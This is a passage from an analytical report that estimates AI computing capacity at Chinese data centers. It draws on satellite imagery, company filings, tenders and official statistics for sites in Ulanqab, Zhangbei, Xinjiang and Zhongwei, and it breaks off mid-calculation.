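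Epoch AI does not mention a discount for empty racks at VNET's campus, though it applied one at Horinger. Multiplying by VNET's company-wide occupancy of 74% would reduce the estimate from 123,000 to about 91,000 H100e. The campus's actual occupancy could be quite different. In June 2026, VNET's "mature" wholesale data centers were 92.5% full, which would mean 114,000 H100e here, and those still filling up were 36.6% full, which would mean 45,000. The 92.5% is high by definition, because VNET calls a wholesale data center mature only once it is at least 80% full.

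The filings give more support to Epoch AI's projection of 700 MW by September 2027, which requires another 479 MW. In August 2026, VNET (2026) told analysts that it planned to deliver 585 MW in the 12 months to June 2027, most of it in Ulanqab. The campus would need about 82% of those deliveries, or a somewhat smaller share if deliveries in the third quarter of 2027 also count. This is plausible if there are no delays, but installing the customers' servers could take longer than bringing the capacity into service.

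### Is the tenant ByteDance?

Epoch AI names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as the possible owner and user of the chips, but labels both roles "speculative", its lowest confidence grade.

There is good evidence that ByteDance is a VNET customer. In March 2026, The Star, citing Bloomberg, reported that ByteDance had ordered about 500 MW of capacity from VNET, according to Yahoo Finance. VNET later described an order for 510 MW from "a leading internet company". These are very likely the same order, since the sizes and dates closely match.

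The location of the capacity is less clear, since the press report didn't name a campus. VNET's statements about location can also mislead. The company had six data centers under construction in August 2026, five in the "Greater Beijing area" and one in the Yangtze River Delta, around Shanghai. Since most of the coming deliveries are in Ulanqab, VNET must count Ulanqab as part of Greater Beijing. The city is about 240 kilometers from the capital, according to Huxiu's *My Fifth-Tier Hometown Became the "Token Capital"* (2026). A second large order from an unnamed cloud provider, for 345 MW in the "Greater Beijing area", could therefore be for Ulanqab too.

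Timing is a bigger problem, because ByteDance placed its order in 2026 and Epoch AI thinks the four buildings were running by December 2025. Even if all 500 MW are for Ulanqab, they are probably in later buildings. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei also rent from VNET for their cloud businesses, according to Morningstar's *VNET Group Inc*, and any of them could be in the first four. VNET's revenue doesn't narrow this down much, since its top 20 customers together account for 59.4% of it (Quartr's *VNET Group (VNET) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026)). Asking local people might help more, since a taxi driver in Ulanqab told Liu and Li which companies' data sat in which buildings, although this is supposed to be confidential.

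The one hint about the chips in the filings is that VNET's managers expected customers to move in faster in the second half of 2026 because production of Chinese chips was rising. This suggests that many of the company's customers are waiting for Chinese chips, but it is weaker evidence about buildings that opened in 2025, and the chips may not be Huawei's Ascend 910C.

### Zhangbei and the H20

The owner of the Zhangbei campus is known, and Epoch AI rates Alibaba as the likely user. Construction started around May 2024. By September 2025, a large substation was connected to transmission lines and new chillers looked complete on Buildings 1 to 3, so Epoch AI counted those three buildings as running, with 85 MW.

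In late December 2025, the chillers on the other three buildings also looked complete, but some of those on Buildings 4 and 5 had snow in their fan openings. A working chiller blows out warm air that melts snow, so those units were probably off. As at Horinger, though, idle cooling units don't prove that the servers are off, especially in winter. Epoch AI expected all three buildings to be ready by January 3, 2026, and doubled its power estimate to 169 MW. It has no later high-resolution image of the site to check that forecast, which accounts for half of the estimate.

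Some of the servers may not be for AI. Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centers, told Chen (*Big Tech Companies Flock to Ulanqab*, 2026) that Zhangjiakou, which includes Zhangbei county, was Alibaba Cloud's largest base in China during the cloud computing era, but that Ulanqab is far ahead for AI. If Alibaba uses part of the campus for ordinary cloud services, even 32,000 H100e could be too high.

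Epoch AI assumes the AI chips are Nvidia H20s. Nvidia made the H20 for China, reducing its computing speed enough to comply with the American export rules of the time. One H20 equals about 0.15 H100e, so the estimate implies roughly 213,000 H20s. At VNET's campus, Epoch AI assumes Huawei's 910C, which is five times as fast. The table shows the results with the two assumptions swapped.

| Campus | IT power | Assumed chip | H100e per MW | H100e | H100e with the other chip |
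|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | 557 | 123,000 | 42,000 |
| Alibaba, Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 189 | 32,000 | 94,000 |

For example, 169 MW at 557 H100e per MW gives about 94,000 H100e. Changing the assumed chip multiplies or divides the result by 2.9, while Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The chip assumption is therefore the largest source of error, and better satellite images would do little to reduce it. If the chip assumptions for both campuses were wrong, Zhangbei would have more than twice the computing capacity of VNET's campus instead of about a quarter.

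The same issue affects the forecast for Ulanqab. Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100e in September 2027, which keeps the ratio of computing capacity to power nearly constant. But later buildings will probably receive newer chips. If all the added 479 MW went to Huawei's 950DT, at the ratio Epoch AI uses for Building 6 in Horinger, the total would be about 257,000 H100e.

### Why H100e undersells the H20

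H100e measures how fast a chip can calculate, which matters most for training. Memory speed often limits how fast a language model can answer a user. The model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece the chips must read a large part of the model from memory but do relatively few calculations with each number.

The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes per second for the most common H100. In total memory speed, 213,000 H20s would match about 254,000 H100s, eight times the H100e figure. Epoch AI's estimate implies roughly 162,000 Ascend 910Cs at VNET's campus. Each reads about 3.2 terabytes per second, so together they would match about 155,000 H100s. By this measure, Zhangbei would be more capable than VNET's campus, with less power.

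The practical advantage is smaller than this, because the H20 is slow at the many additional calculations needed to process a long prompt or answer many users at once. Still, the 32,000 H100e figure does not measure how many users Zhangbei could serve.

### A check against the city's total

An official figure for Ulanqab suggests that 123,000 H100e is too high for VNET's campus. *This Underrated Grassland City Is Packed with Internet Giants* (Phoenix AI Research Institute, 2026) reports that the city had 172,000 P of computing capacity in operation at the end of June 2026, more than 90% of it for AI. If the city counts in 16-bit formats, as Hohhot probably does, 123,000 H100e would be about 122,000 P, or 71% of the city's total.

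That seems far too much for one campus. Huxiu reports that Goldman Sachs estimates customers were using 800 MW in the city in 2025, and the campus's 221 MW is only about 28% of that. Other operators also run AI servers in the city. Xinhua reports that Centrin Data operates ten buildings at a campus that has supported the training of several large models.

With H20s, VNET's campus would provide about 24% of the city's computing capacity, much closer to its share of the power. This doesn't prove the chips are H20s. Half-empty halls with 910Cs would provide about 36%, and older Huawei chips would also lower the figure. The city may also have missed some private servers in its count. But the more likely explanations involving the campus itself all imply fewer than 123,000 H100e.

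### DeepSeek and the 12.5 GW pipeline

DeepSeek has the most ambitious reported plan in Ulanqab, though it hasn't confirmed it. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Bloomberg described a site of about 1 GW that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The company reportedly wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for its Inner Mongolian data center. TechNode adds that the chips would run finished models and that the schedule depends on Huawei's production.

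All of this comes from unnamed sources, and other outlets that repeat it add little evidence. Even Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites Bloomberg for the plan. The numbers are at least consistent with each other. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger is based on half an H100e and nearly 1.8 kilowatts per chip. At those rates, 160,000 chips would provide about 80,000 H100e and need about 285 MW. That is less than a third of 1 GW, which fits TechNode's statement that the order would fill only part of the site. For now, a map of operating capacity should list DeepSeek's site at zero.

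The same caution applies to the city as a whole. Huxiu reports that Goldman Sachs counted 12.5 GW of data center commitments in Ulanqab by June 2026, but this includes projects that are running, unfinished or only planned. Only about 1.2 GW was in operation in 2025. When Huxiu's writer visited the newest projects, in the city's Jining district, most of the companies there were still doing paperwork. They could start building after the ground thaws in spring and open in late 2027 at the earliest.

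There is real construction elsewhere in the city. Officials told Xinhua that 22 computing projects were under way in one development zone, with nearly 30,000 workers. VNET's campus shows a similar but smaller gap. Epoch AI counts 221 MW as running there, while the company plans about 1.3 GW in the city.

Electricity use gives a better idea of what is running. Ulanqab's computing industry used 4.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 and was expected to use 9 billion in 2026, according to Xinhua. That averages about 490 MW in 2025 and 1,030 MW in 2026. The 2025 average fits Goldman's 800 MW reasonably well, since capacity grew during the year and servers rarely draw their maximum. The 2026 average is about 8% of the 12.5 GW.

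A company can also announce an opening before the work is finished. Envision, a Chinese energy company, declared its first AI data center in Ulanqab in production on August 6, 2026. Zheng (2026) reports in *Ulanqab's Cattle Walk Among the Computing Centers* that the contractor was still finishing and testing it on October 24. If the August date is treated as the end of construction, adding Epoch AI's three months would put the real start in November, which fits the contractor's account better than Envision's.

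## Xinjiang's planned Nvidia data centers: reading tenders and investment approvals

Epoch AI had to guess which chips were inside VNET's and Alibaba's campuses. Developers in Xinjiang, in China's far west, named the chip model in their planning documents, but outsiders don't know whether they ever got the chips.

In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips to fulfil its AI ambitions* described plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in China's western deserts. The reporters found the plans in investment approvals, tenders and company filings. The chips were H100s and H200s, which nobody could legally sell to China without a US license, and the US government had granted none. H200s have more memory than H100s but calculate at the same speed, so the planned chips equal about 115,000 H100e, around 40% more than Cottier and Bye's estimate for the operating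 part of Huawei's Horinger campus.

### Three dozen or 39 data centers

Secondary reports disagree about the number of data centers. Chinese authorities approved 39 data center investment projects in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai in the last quarter of 2024, according to Bloomberg's podcast *China's Plans to Make AI a Utility* (2025). Bloomberg's article says "some three dozen" data centers, which is probably the same count, rounded. Zuhair's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers* then turned this into exactly 36, and TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* into "over 36". Neither seems to have counted independently. A few of the 39 approvals may not mention Nvidia chips, which would also explain the lower number.

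Most of the 39 projects share one compound in Yiwu County, in eastern Xinjiang, according to the podcast, so neither figure is a count of sites. There are fewer than 39 separate campuses to look for on satellite images. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* puts about 70% of the planned computing power in one compound and suggests that the compound might be in Urumqi, the regional capital. Yiwu is much more likely, because Bloomberg's reporters went there. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* treats the compound as one data center and places the other 38 elsewhere, which contradicts the podcast.

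Tom's Hardware adds that the projects would need more than 14,000 servers. Nvidia's usual H100 and H200 servers hold eight chips each:

- 14,000 × 8 = 112,000 chips
- 115,000 / 8 = 14,375 servers

The two totals are consistent, since both are lower bounds. They may not be independent, because Bloomberg could have calculated one from the other. Tom's Hardware also gives 80,500 chips for Yiwu, but that figure is simply 70% of 115,000.

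An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Multiplying by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the network gives about 1.22 kilowatts per chip. All 115,000 chips would need about 140 MW of IT power, and Yiwu's share about 98 MW. Yiwu's share is a third of what the four Horinger buildings could support, so the plan for Yiwu doesn't require an unusually large site.

According to RCR Wireless, Bloomberg's article named only one developer, Nyocor, a partly state-owned energy company from Tianjin. Nyocor planned to install 625 servers with 5,000 chips, starting with 250 servers and 2,000 chips. (The podcast's transcript gives the starting number as 2,100 chips, almost certainly a mishearing of "2,000 H100".) Nyocor sells its computing power to Infinigence AI, which rents it out to AI developers.

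### The paper trail

A Chinese data center can leave six kinds of record, roughly in the order below. Few projects have all six in public.

| Record | Who publishes it | What helps with sizing | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project registration or approval | Local investment authorities, usually the development and reform commission | Planned servers or racks, chip model, budget, phases | That the developer has the money, the customers or the chips |
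| Energy-conservation review | Provincial or local energy-conservation authorities | Expected yearly energy use, sometimes racks and PUE | That the site will ever use that much |
| Environmental notice | Local ecology and environment bureau | Transformer ratings, coordinates, later phases | What is inside the building |
| Tender | The buyer or its procurement agent | Number of servers, chip model, maximum price, delivery date | That any supplier can deliver |
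| Award notice | The buyer or its procurement agent | Supplier and final price | That the servers arrived and work |
| Completion filing | Local construction authorities | Finished building and date | That anyone has installed servers |

Investment approvals are the easiest of these records to overrate. A company with an ordinary commercial project usually just registers its plan, and officials check whether the project is allowed, not whether the company can carry it out. Approval is therefore weak evidence that 2,000 H100s will arrive.

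An energy review would be the best of the six for estimating power. Dividing the yearly consumption by 8,760 hours gives the average power, so a site that uses 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year averages 114 MW. If that average is 70% of capacity, the middle of Epoch AI's usual range, the total facility power capacity is about 163 MW. But the reviews are hard to find. The closest public substitute may be an inspection list like the one from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization. One part of its 2026 inspection covers computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks. China's official statistics count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, so a data center on that part of the list should have at least 2 MW of IT power, which is a very low minimum for an AI site.

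Environmental notices can include much more detail about power, as the substation approvals in Datong did, but they cover the electrical supply and not the servers.

The difference between a tender and an award notice matters most for tracking the chips. Agencies that buy for state or state-affiliated organizations must check that a supplier can deliver before they name it the winner, according to Reuters. In an earlier investigation of restricted Nvidia chips, Reuters analyzed only tenders with announced winners. The awards it found were small, with the largest worth 1.86 million yuan, or about $259,000. Private companies can generally buy servers without a public tender, so a missing award notice doesn't show that a private developer failed to get its chips.

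The completion filing comes last and, as at Horinger, concerns the building and not the servers.

By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects Bloomberg found were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless. For the rest, investment approval may have been the only sign of progress.

### Sizing a project from one filing

A single filing can give an analyst a project's budget, hardware, customer and deadline. In an October 2025 filing from Hubei province, in central China, Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology set out plans for a 307 million yuan computing project that would deploy 128 H200 servers for China Unicom, a state-owned telecom company, by March 2026. NDTV's *Explained* (2025), which carries a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers, summarizes the filing.

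- Chips: 128 × 8 = 1,024 H200s, or about 1,024 H100e
- IT power: 1,024 × 1.22 kilowatts = about 1.25 MW
- Total facility power, at a peak PUE of 1.4: about 1.75 MW
- Budget: 307 million / 128 = about 2.4 million yuan per server, or 300,000 yuan (roughly $43,000) per chip

The filing also names the user and gives a budget, which helps show whether the developer is serious. Andy Lin, who led Bloomberg's data work, put the price of an H100 at around $20,000. The filing's budget of $43,000 per chip leaves room for the rest of the server, the network and a black-market premium. A budget a tenth as large would have made the chip count unbelievable.

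These are still plans, and the filing doesn't show that Xiaogan Yunqi had found a supplier or that China Unicom ever used the servers.

Some documents contain inconsistent numbers. NDTV describes a June 2025 tender by a company called Urumqi Jiangsuan for a 20,000-petaflop computing hub in Xinjiang (a petaflop is the "P" in Chinese official figures). The plan combines more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C. If each Huawei server has eight chips, at about 0.78 petaflops per chip in a 16-bit format, those servers alone would provide about 28,000 petaflops, 40% more than the stated total. Perhaps the 4,500 refers to chips instead of servers, or the 20,000 petaflops cover only a first phase. The difference is large enough to warrant reading the original tender before entering its numbers in a database.

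Another project, in Burqin County in northern Xinjiang, dates from October 2024, the same quarter as the 39 approvals. It has a budget of 1.86 billion yuan for 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and 100 with Nvidia H100s or H200s. So even a data center in Xinjiang that has been built and filled with AI servers may not use mainly Nvidia chips.

### Could anyone supply 115,000 chips?

The documents contain no explanation of how the developers would get the chips. Two senior Biden administration officials told Bloomberg they believed China had around 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips. One of them said that number would not be terribly concerning, according to Investing.com's *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul* (2025). The Xinjiang and Qinghai plans would require 4.6 times as many chips as the estimated 25,000, and Yiwu alone would require 3.2 times as many.

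Uncertainty about the 25,000 figure weakens this comparison. Most of the people Bloomberg interviewed said there was no agreed estimate, and other estimates of smuggling into China are far higher. If the true number were several times 25,000, it would no longer rule out the plans.

The stronger objection is that so many chips would be hard to gather in one place. Bloomberg interviewed more than a dozen people who knew about American smuggling investigations, as well as people with direct knowledge of China's black market. Those familiar with the investigations believed that China had some restricted chips, but they knew of no network that could gather more than 100,000 and send them to one place. They also hadn't heard of the Yiwu project. They could have missed a well-hidden network, but 14,000 servers are hard to hide, especially when the buyers have published their plans.

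Smaller purchases are much more plausible. Nyocor's first 2,000 chips would be 8% of the officials' estimate. In July 2025, a company owned by the government of Binhai County, on China's east coast, sought 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s, according to NDTV. Dozens of Chinese universities and research institutes had also bought H200s or tried to.

Nvidia told Bloomberg, as quoted by TweakTown, that "posting a web page asking about restricted products" isn't the same as operating a data center. It added that such large systems are very difficult to smuggle and that it doesn't support or repair restricted products. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down smuggling, but its first point is right and applies to most of the 39 projects. The lack of support is less decisive. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia's specialists usually help set up very large clusters, but that Chinese operators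 might go ahead without them and accept lower performance.

### What the reporters saw in Yiwu

Bloomberg also sent a reporter, James Mayger, who spent three days in Xinjiang. Yiwu is three and a half hours by car from Hami, which is a four-hour flight from Beijing. Using coordinates from the data team, Mayger found large complexes at the exact locations given in the documents. Construction was still going on, and the buildings were three to five stories high with almost no windows.

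This is good evidence that the documents led to real construction. It is very little evidence about chips, since Mayger had never seen a data center before and judged the buildings only from outside. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or refused interview requests, or agreed and then canceled at short notice.

The podcast acknowledged that the chip plans "could all be aspirational". Bloomberg had found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 restricted chips, or that smaller numbers had gone to any central location. Some headlines omitted this caveat. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* presented the plan as a completed purchase, although the article itself raises the question of whether China can get the chips.

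### Why a developer might overstate

A developer loses little by registering a large plan, and may gain from it. Local officials in Xinjiang offered a 20% discount on electricity, along with financial and housing incentives for experts, according to Tom's Hardware. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) notes that local governments across China also attract data centers with subsidies and land. A bigger plan probably makes it easier to ask for more of these incentives. Officials also have reason to welcome big plans, because Beijing wants computing to move west and encourages green energy companies like Nyocor to invest in it.

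A named chip model may also not be a firm commitment. NDTV reports that Beihang University in Beijing issued a tender to rent "H200-level" computing power, which sets a performance standard and doesn't necessarily require H200s. A developer who writes "H100" in a registration may likewise be indicating a level of performance.

Others may have been betting that the rules would change, which they partly did. In December 2025, the US government decided to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, Beijing let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. But Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* describes permits under which Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips when the article appeared. The buyers it names are large technology companies such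 as JD.com and Lenovo, not energy companies building data centers in the desert. MERICS expects smaller companies to move toward Chinese chips.

However, naming a banned chip in a public document invites attention, and a developer who only wanted cheap land could have named Huawei's chips instead. Lin said people generally assumed that some Chinese data centers were using restricted Nvidia chips, but was surprised that companies declared it openly and in such numbers. The most plausible reading is that many developers really wanted H100s and H200s but had no secure source for them.

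### What was running a year later

The plans can be checked against official figures from 2026, although these don't include the chip models. Yu (2026), writing for the state-run *Xinjiang Daily*, describes a computing zone of 1,400 mu (about 93 hectares) in Yiwu, very probably the compound in Bloomberg's investigation. Its main data center, Tianshan Smart Valley, has a planned capacity of more than 60,000 P. By the end of January 2026, 17 computing companies had moved into the zone. They had 7,500 P in use, and another 14,500 P were being connected.

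An H100 provides about 0.99 P in 16-bit formats, which Chinese officials probably use. The planned 60,000 P would then equal about 61,000 H100s, roughly the scale that Bloomberg found in the approvals. But the capacity in use can't have been more than:

- 7,500 / 0.99 = about 7,600 H100s

That is 9% of the 80,500 chips planned for Yiwu, and it assumes every chip in the zone was an H100. If officials count in 8-bit formats, the limit is about 3,800 H100s. Even with the 14,500 P still being connected, the zone would have at most about 22,000 H100s, or 28% of the plan.

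Tuoli County, in northwestern Xinjiang, has a similar gap between registered and running capacity. Its computing park had 12,500 P running, about a sixth of the 75,000 P that companies there had registered with the authorities. The park expected to reach 30,000 P by the end of 2026, which would still be 40% of the registered capacity.

Xinjiang had nearly 30,000 P of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026, according to the newspaper of China's National Bureau of Statistics, but local figures add up to more. Yu's article gives more than 20,000 P for a computing park in the city of Karamay at the end of 2025, and adding Yiwu and Tuoli brings the total to 40,000 P. The regional figure may leave out Tuoli, because it comes with a list of four computing clusters (Urumqi, Changji, Karamay and Hami, which includes Yiwu). Karamay's total may also include ordinary servers.

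Adding Tuoli's 12,500 P to the regional figure gives at most about 42,500 P, equivalent to 43,000 H100s if every AI chip in Xinjiang were an H100. This is 37% of the 115,000 planned chips, although some of those were meant for Qinghai. The real share of Nvidia chips must be much lower, because chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies are now running at scale in the northwest, according to Xinhua's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026).

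Operators might keep smuggled chips out of official statistics, but it would be odd for the same companies to name the chips in their registrations and then hide them from local officials eager to report growth. An unreported cluster of 80,000 H100s in Yiwu is very unlikely, but a few thousand restricted chips somewhere in the zone would fit all the evidence.

Xinhua's reporters saw hundreds of servers running in a 200-square-meter room at Tianshan Smart Valley, and three customers were competing for one company's capacity. Paruq Yehya, who heads a local digital development bureau, said equipment had arrived but qualified staff had not.

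### What contracts reveal about China Telecom

Contracts come later than approvals, and they can show who works for whom even when they don't reveal a data center's size. Kondi, an analyst at the American nonprofit C4ADS, used both contracts and approvals to study Xinjiang's surveillance system. The study started with about 420,000 projects approved by the regional authorities or by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a paramilitary organization that runs cities, farms and companies. Kondi searched these for the Chinese term for "data center" and then traced the companies involved and their owners.

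One case study covers the Xinjiang branch of China Telecom, a state-owned company under American sanctions. Kondi found contracts to build and maintain a server facility for a statistics bureau, look after an equipment room for the XPCC's education bureau, and build the XPCC's medical insurance platform. The insurance platform is the most expensive of the branch's XPCC contracts, at about 7.6 million yuan, enough to buy three H200 servers at the price in the Hubei filing. These contracts matter a great deal for the study's subject, surveillance and human rights, but add almost nothing to a map of AI computing capacity.

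According to the study, China Telecom operates at least four data centers in the region, in Aksu, Urumqi, Hami and Korla. That number comes from a company map and a commercial directory, not from the contracts, and there is no estimate of the data centers' power.

A contract can describe equipment in detail without showing that it was ever installed. In another of Kondi's examples, a vocational school in Yanqi County ordered a surveillance system for 796,900 yuan in October 2024. The specifications include 15 facial recognition devices and ten desktop computers with Nvidia gaming cards that fall below the export limits. The work was due by March 2025, but Kondi found no public source that confirms its status.

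C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) covers purchases across China. In contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American AI chips for about 11.9 million yuan, or 213,000 yuan each. The fact sheet distinguishes awarded contracts, such as one for four A100s for a state-owned research institute, from tenders, such as one for two A800s for Shanghai Maritime University.

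The figures of 56 and 115,000 chips measure different things. The first is a minimum for actual purchases by one kind of buyer, and the second is the total in commercial developers' plans. C4ADS also notes that buyers often hide restricted chips inside large orders with many products, so a search for chip names will miss some.

### Records that foreigners can no longer open

All of this work depends on access to Chinese websites, which has narrowed. By May 2023, overseas users could no longer open the company registry data of Wind, a Chinese financial data provider, though they could still see its other data, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). The registry databases of Qichacha and TianYanCha, two similar services, had also been unavailable outside mainland China for some time. These databases list shareholders and affiliates, which a researcher needs to find out who is behind an unfamiliar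 company in a tender.

MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* (February 2024) found that the government was publishing less information and requiring private data providers to restrict foreign access. It cites geopolitical tension as a main cause, since officials worry that foreigners will use the information against China.

Government websites publish approvals and environmental notices, but more than half of them now can't be opened from abroad either, according to a study that California Insider describes. About 10% seem to block foreign visitors explicitly, and another 40% time out. A timeout can be deliberate, but it can also come from a slow server or a poor international connection.

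This makes missing records even harder to interpret. A researcher abroad who finds no tender for a building in Yiwu can't tell whether the developer never issued one, bought the servers privately, or published the tender on a site that doesn't load. Other people's work is also harder to check. C4ADS keeps most of the contracts behind its Xinjiang study in its own files, so readers have to request them instead of following a link.

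## East Data West Computing: using a state program to find sites

Investment approvals and tenders are easiest to find when a researcher already knows which county to search. China's East Data West Computing program helps narrow the search, since it has steered data centers toward a short public list of places since 2022. An official at the NDRC, the main planning agency, argued at the time that eastern China was running short of land and energy for large data centers and that western regions could do some of its computing, according to Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country’s West*.

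### Hubs and clusters

The NDRC first published the idea for the program in March 2020 and launched construction in February 2022 (Hanso, *More Than Meets the AI*, 2025). The *Implementation Plan for Computing Hubs* (2021) warned officials against a rush to build that would leave supply and demand out of balance.

The program has eight hubs, each a large region or a whole province. It also has ten clusters, which are the smaller areas inside the hubs where data centers are supposed to go. Hanso's list of investors gives a first idea of whose buildings to expect.

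| Hub | Clusters | Investors include |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Alibaba, VNET, China Telecom |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Huawei, ByteDance, China Mobile |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | ByteDance, Baidu, China Unicom |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | China Mobile, China Telecom |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Tencent, Huawei, China Construction Bank |
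| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Huawei, China Mobile, several banks |
| Gansu | Qingyang | China Mobile |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Tencent, Baidu, Amazon Web Services |

The first three hubs surround the richest cities in eastern China, so a data center in a hub isn't necessarily in the west.

The NDRC sets the overall plan, and the National Data Administration, founded in 2023, coordinates the work. Provinces organize construction, usually through a group led by a senior provincial official. The three state-owned telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) are probably the most important builders, alongside private companies such as Huawei and ByteDance. The operators also help connect the sites. In Guizhou, their local branches and the provincial power grid will jointly run a node that links the province's computing to the national network, according to *Guizhou named among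 first national computing power interconnection hubs* (2026).

### The official figures

China's data centers of all kinds had more than 13.73 million standard racks nationwide at the end of 2025, according to a National Data Administration report summarized in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). At the official 2.5 kW per rack, that is about 34 GW of IT power.

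The investment figures are easy to mix up. Direct investment in the eight hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, and officials credited it with bringing in more than 200 billion yuan in total. Yicai Global cites a 2022 estimate by the state broadcaster CCTV of more than 400 billion yuan *per year*, while Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* gives 400 billion as the planned investment for the whole program. In July 2026 the NDRC forecast 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mostly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That forecast covers computing networks nationwide, so it can't be compared with the 43.5 billion yuan already invested in the hubs.

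Some clusters report their AI computing capacity, which gives a rough idea of their share of the national total, 1.59 million P at the end of 2025.

| Place | AI computing capacity | Date | Share of national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhongwei | 130,000 P | End of 2025 | 8% |
| Hohhot (includes most of Horinger) | about 120,000 P | June 2026 | 8% |
| Qingyang | more than 100,000 P | End of 2025 | 6% |

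The Zhongwei figure comes from Gu's *How “Watts” Become “Bits”* (2026), the Hohhot figure from Lian (2026), and the Qingyang figure from Hu and Ma's *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (2026). Together the three cities would have about 22% of the national total, if their figures all use the same number format. A share for all eight hubs would help a mapper very little, since the hubs include Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

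### Mapping Zhongwei

Zhongwei, a small desert city in Ningxia, is a good place to try the method. By the end of 2025 it had 230,000 standard racks and 186,000 computing cards, according to Gu, and several operators there have published the size of their campuses.

The search can start in the Zhongwei Industrial Park, where Zhongwei's first data centers were built. w.media's *Northwest China’s Cloud Computing Base Accelerates Expansion* (2022) gives the complex an area of about 3,530 hectares, equal to a square roughly six kilometers on each side, which is small enough to search by eye. A 500 MW solar farm five kilometers from the data center park is a useful landmark. Its owner has built four 110-kilovolt lines and two switching stations that connect it directly to the data centers.

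The second step is to compare free Sentinel-2 images from successive dates and mark cleared land and large new roofs. The known campuses are big enough to detect this way. China Unicom's covers about 23 hectares, or 2,300 Sentinel-2 pixels, according to Zhang (2026), who visited for the news site Huanqiu. A park owned by China Communications Construction Company (CCCC) covers about 15 hectares.

The third step is to match what appears on the images to named projects.

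| Site | Land | Published capacity | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Unicom | 23 hectares, to exceed 107 | Room for 120,000 standard racks; nearly 2 GW of IT power after expansion | Clearing next to the existing campus in 2026 |
| China Telecom | Unknown | A cluster of 30,000 AI cards | Large halls with few chillers |
| CCCC | 15 hectares | More than 140 MW of IT power | Finished halls and a substation |
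| Xuanhe section | Unknown | None yet | Clearing near a new waterworks |

The mapper can add more names from the public dataset used in the Sinocities article, which Andrew Stokols compiled in 2024 from news reports and company announcements. The dataset needs updating for Zhongwei. The article describes Zhongwei as one of the smaller and slower clusters, but a city official told Gu that racks and computing capacity there had doubled every year since 2023. Government award lists can help identify single buildings. For example, the list of national green data centers for 2023, published by the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, includes Building A of an Alibaba data center in Ulanqab and Building 5 of a ByteDance site.

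Land area also provides a simple check on announcements. CCCC plans about 9 MW of IT power per hectare, while China Unicom's 2 GW on 107 hectares would need about 19 MW per hectare. Denser servers or taller buildings could explain the difference, but 2 GW is more than six times the electricity load of Zhongwei's entire cloud industry in May 2026. China Unicom said it would finish buying and building on the new land during 2026. If free images show bare ground there at the end of the year, the plan is late.

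Xuanhe, a town where the data center cluster is expanding, shows how to find sites before anyone announces them. In January 2026 the Zhongwei Ecology and Environment Bureau (2026) approved a waterworks for this new part of the cluster. The plant will supply 30,000 cubic meters a day through 3.84 kilometers of distribution pipe, so its first customers should be within about four kilometers. Two months later, Ningxia Water Group (2026) invited bids for construction testing at a sewage works for the same area, which suggests that construction had started or was about to. The waterworks takes up 17 hectares, more than CCCC's whole park, so the first big clearing in Xuanhe may not be for a data center.

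### When to buy detailed images

Once a campus's halls look complete, the last step is to buy a high-resolution image and study the cooling equipment, as Epoch AI did at Horinger.

This will probably work less well in Zhongwei. China Telecom cools its halls there with outside air, so they may have few of the chillers that Epoch AI's cooling model relies on. China Unicom has developed liquid cooling with Tencent that uses water at 35 to 40°C, which is warm enough to cool without chillers. The model could badly underestimate both sites' power, and the capacity of their substations would be better evidence.

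Zhongwei's electricity use helps bound its total data center capacity. The city's cloud industry had a load of 313.5 MW in May 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026). A manager at the solar company gave Gu similar figures of 105 MW of existing load and 192 MW of added load, or 297 MW together. If the city's data centers use the usual 60 to 80% of their capacity, they should have about 390 to 520 MW of total facility power.

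The reported number of cards fits within that. Assuming 1.5 kilowatts per card, as at Horinger, and a peak PUE of 1.2:

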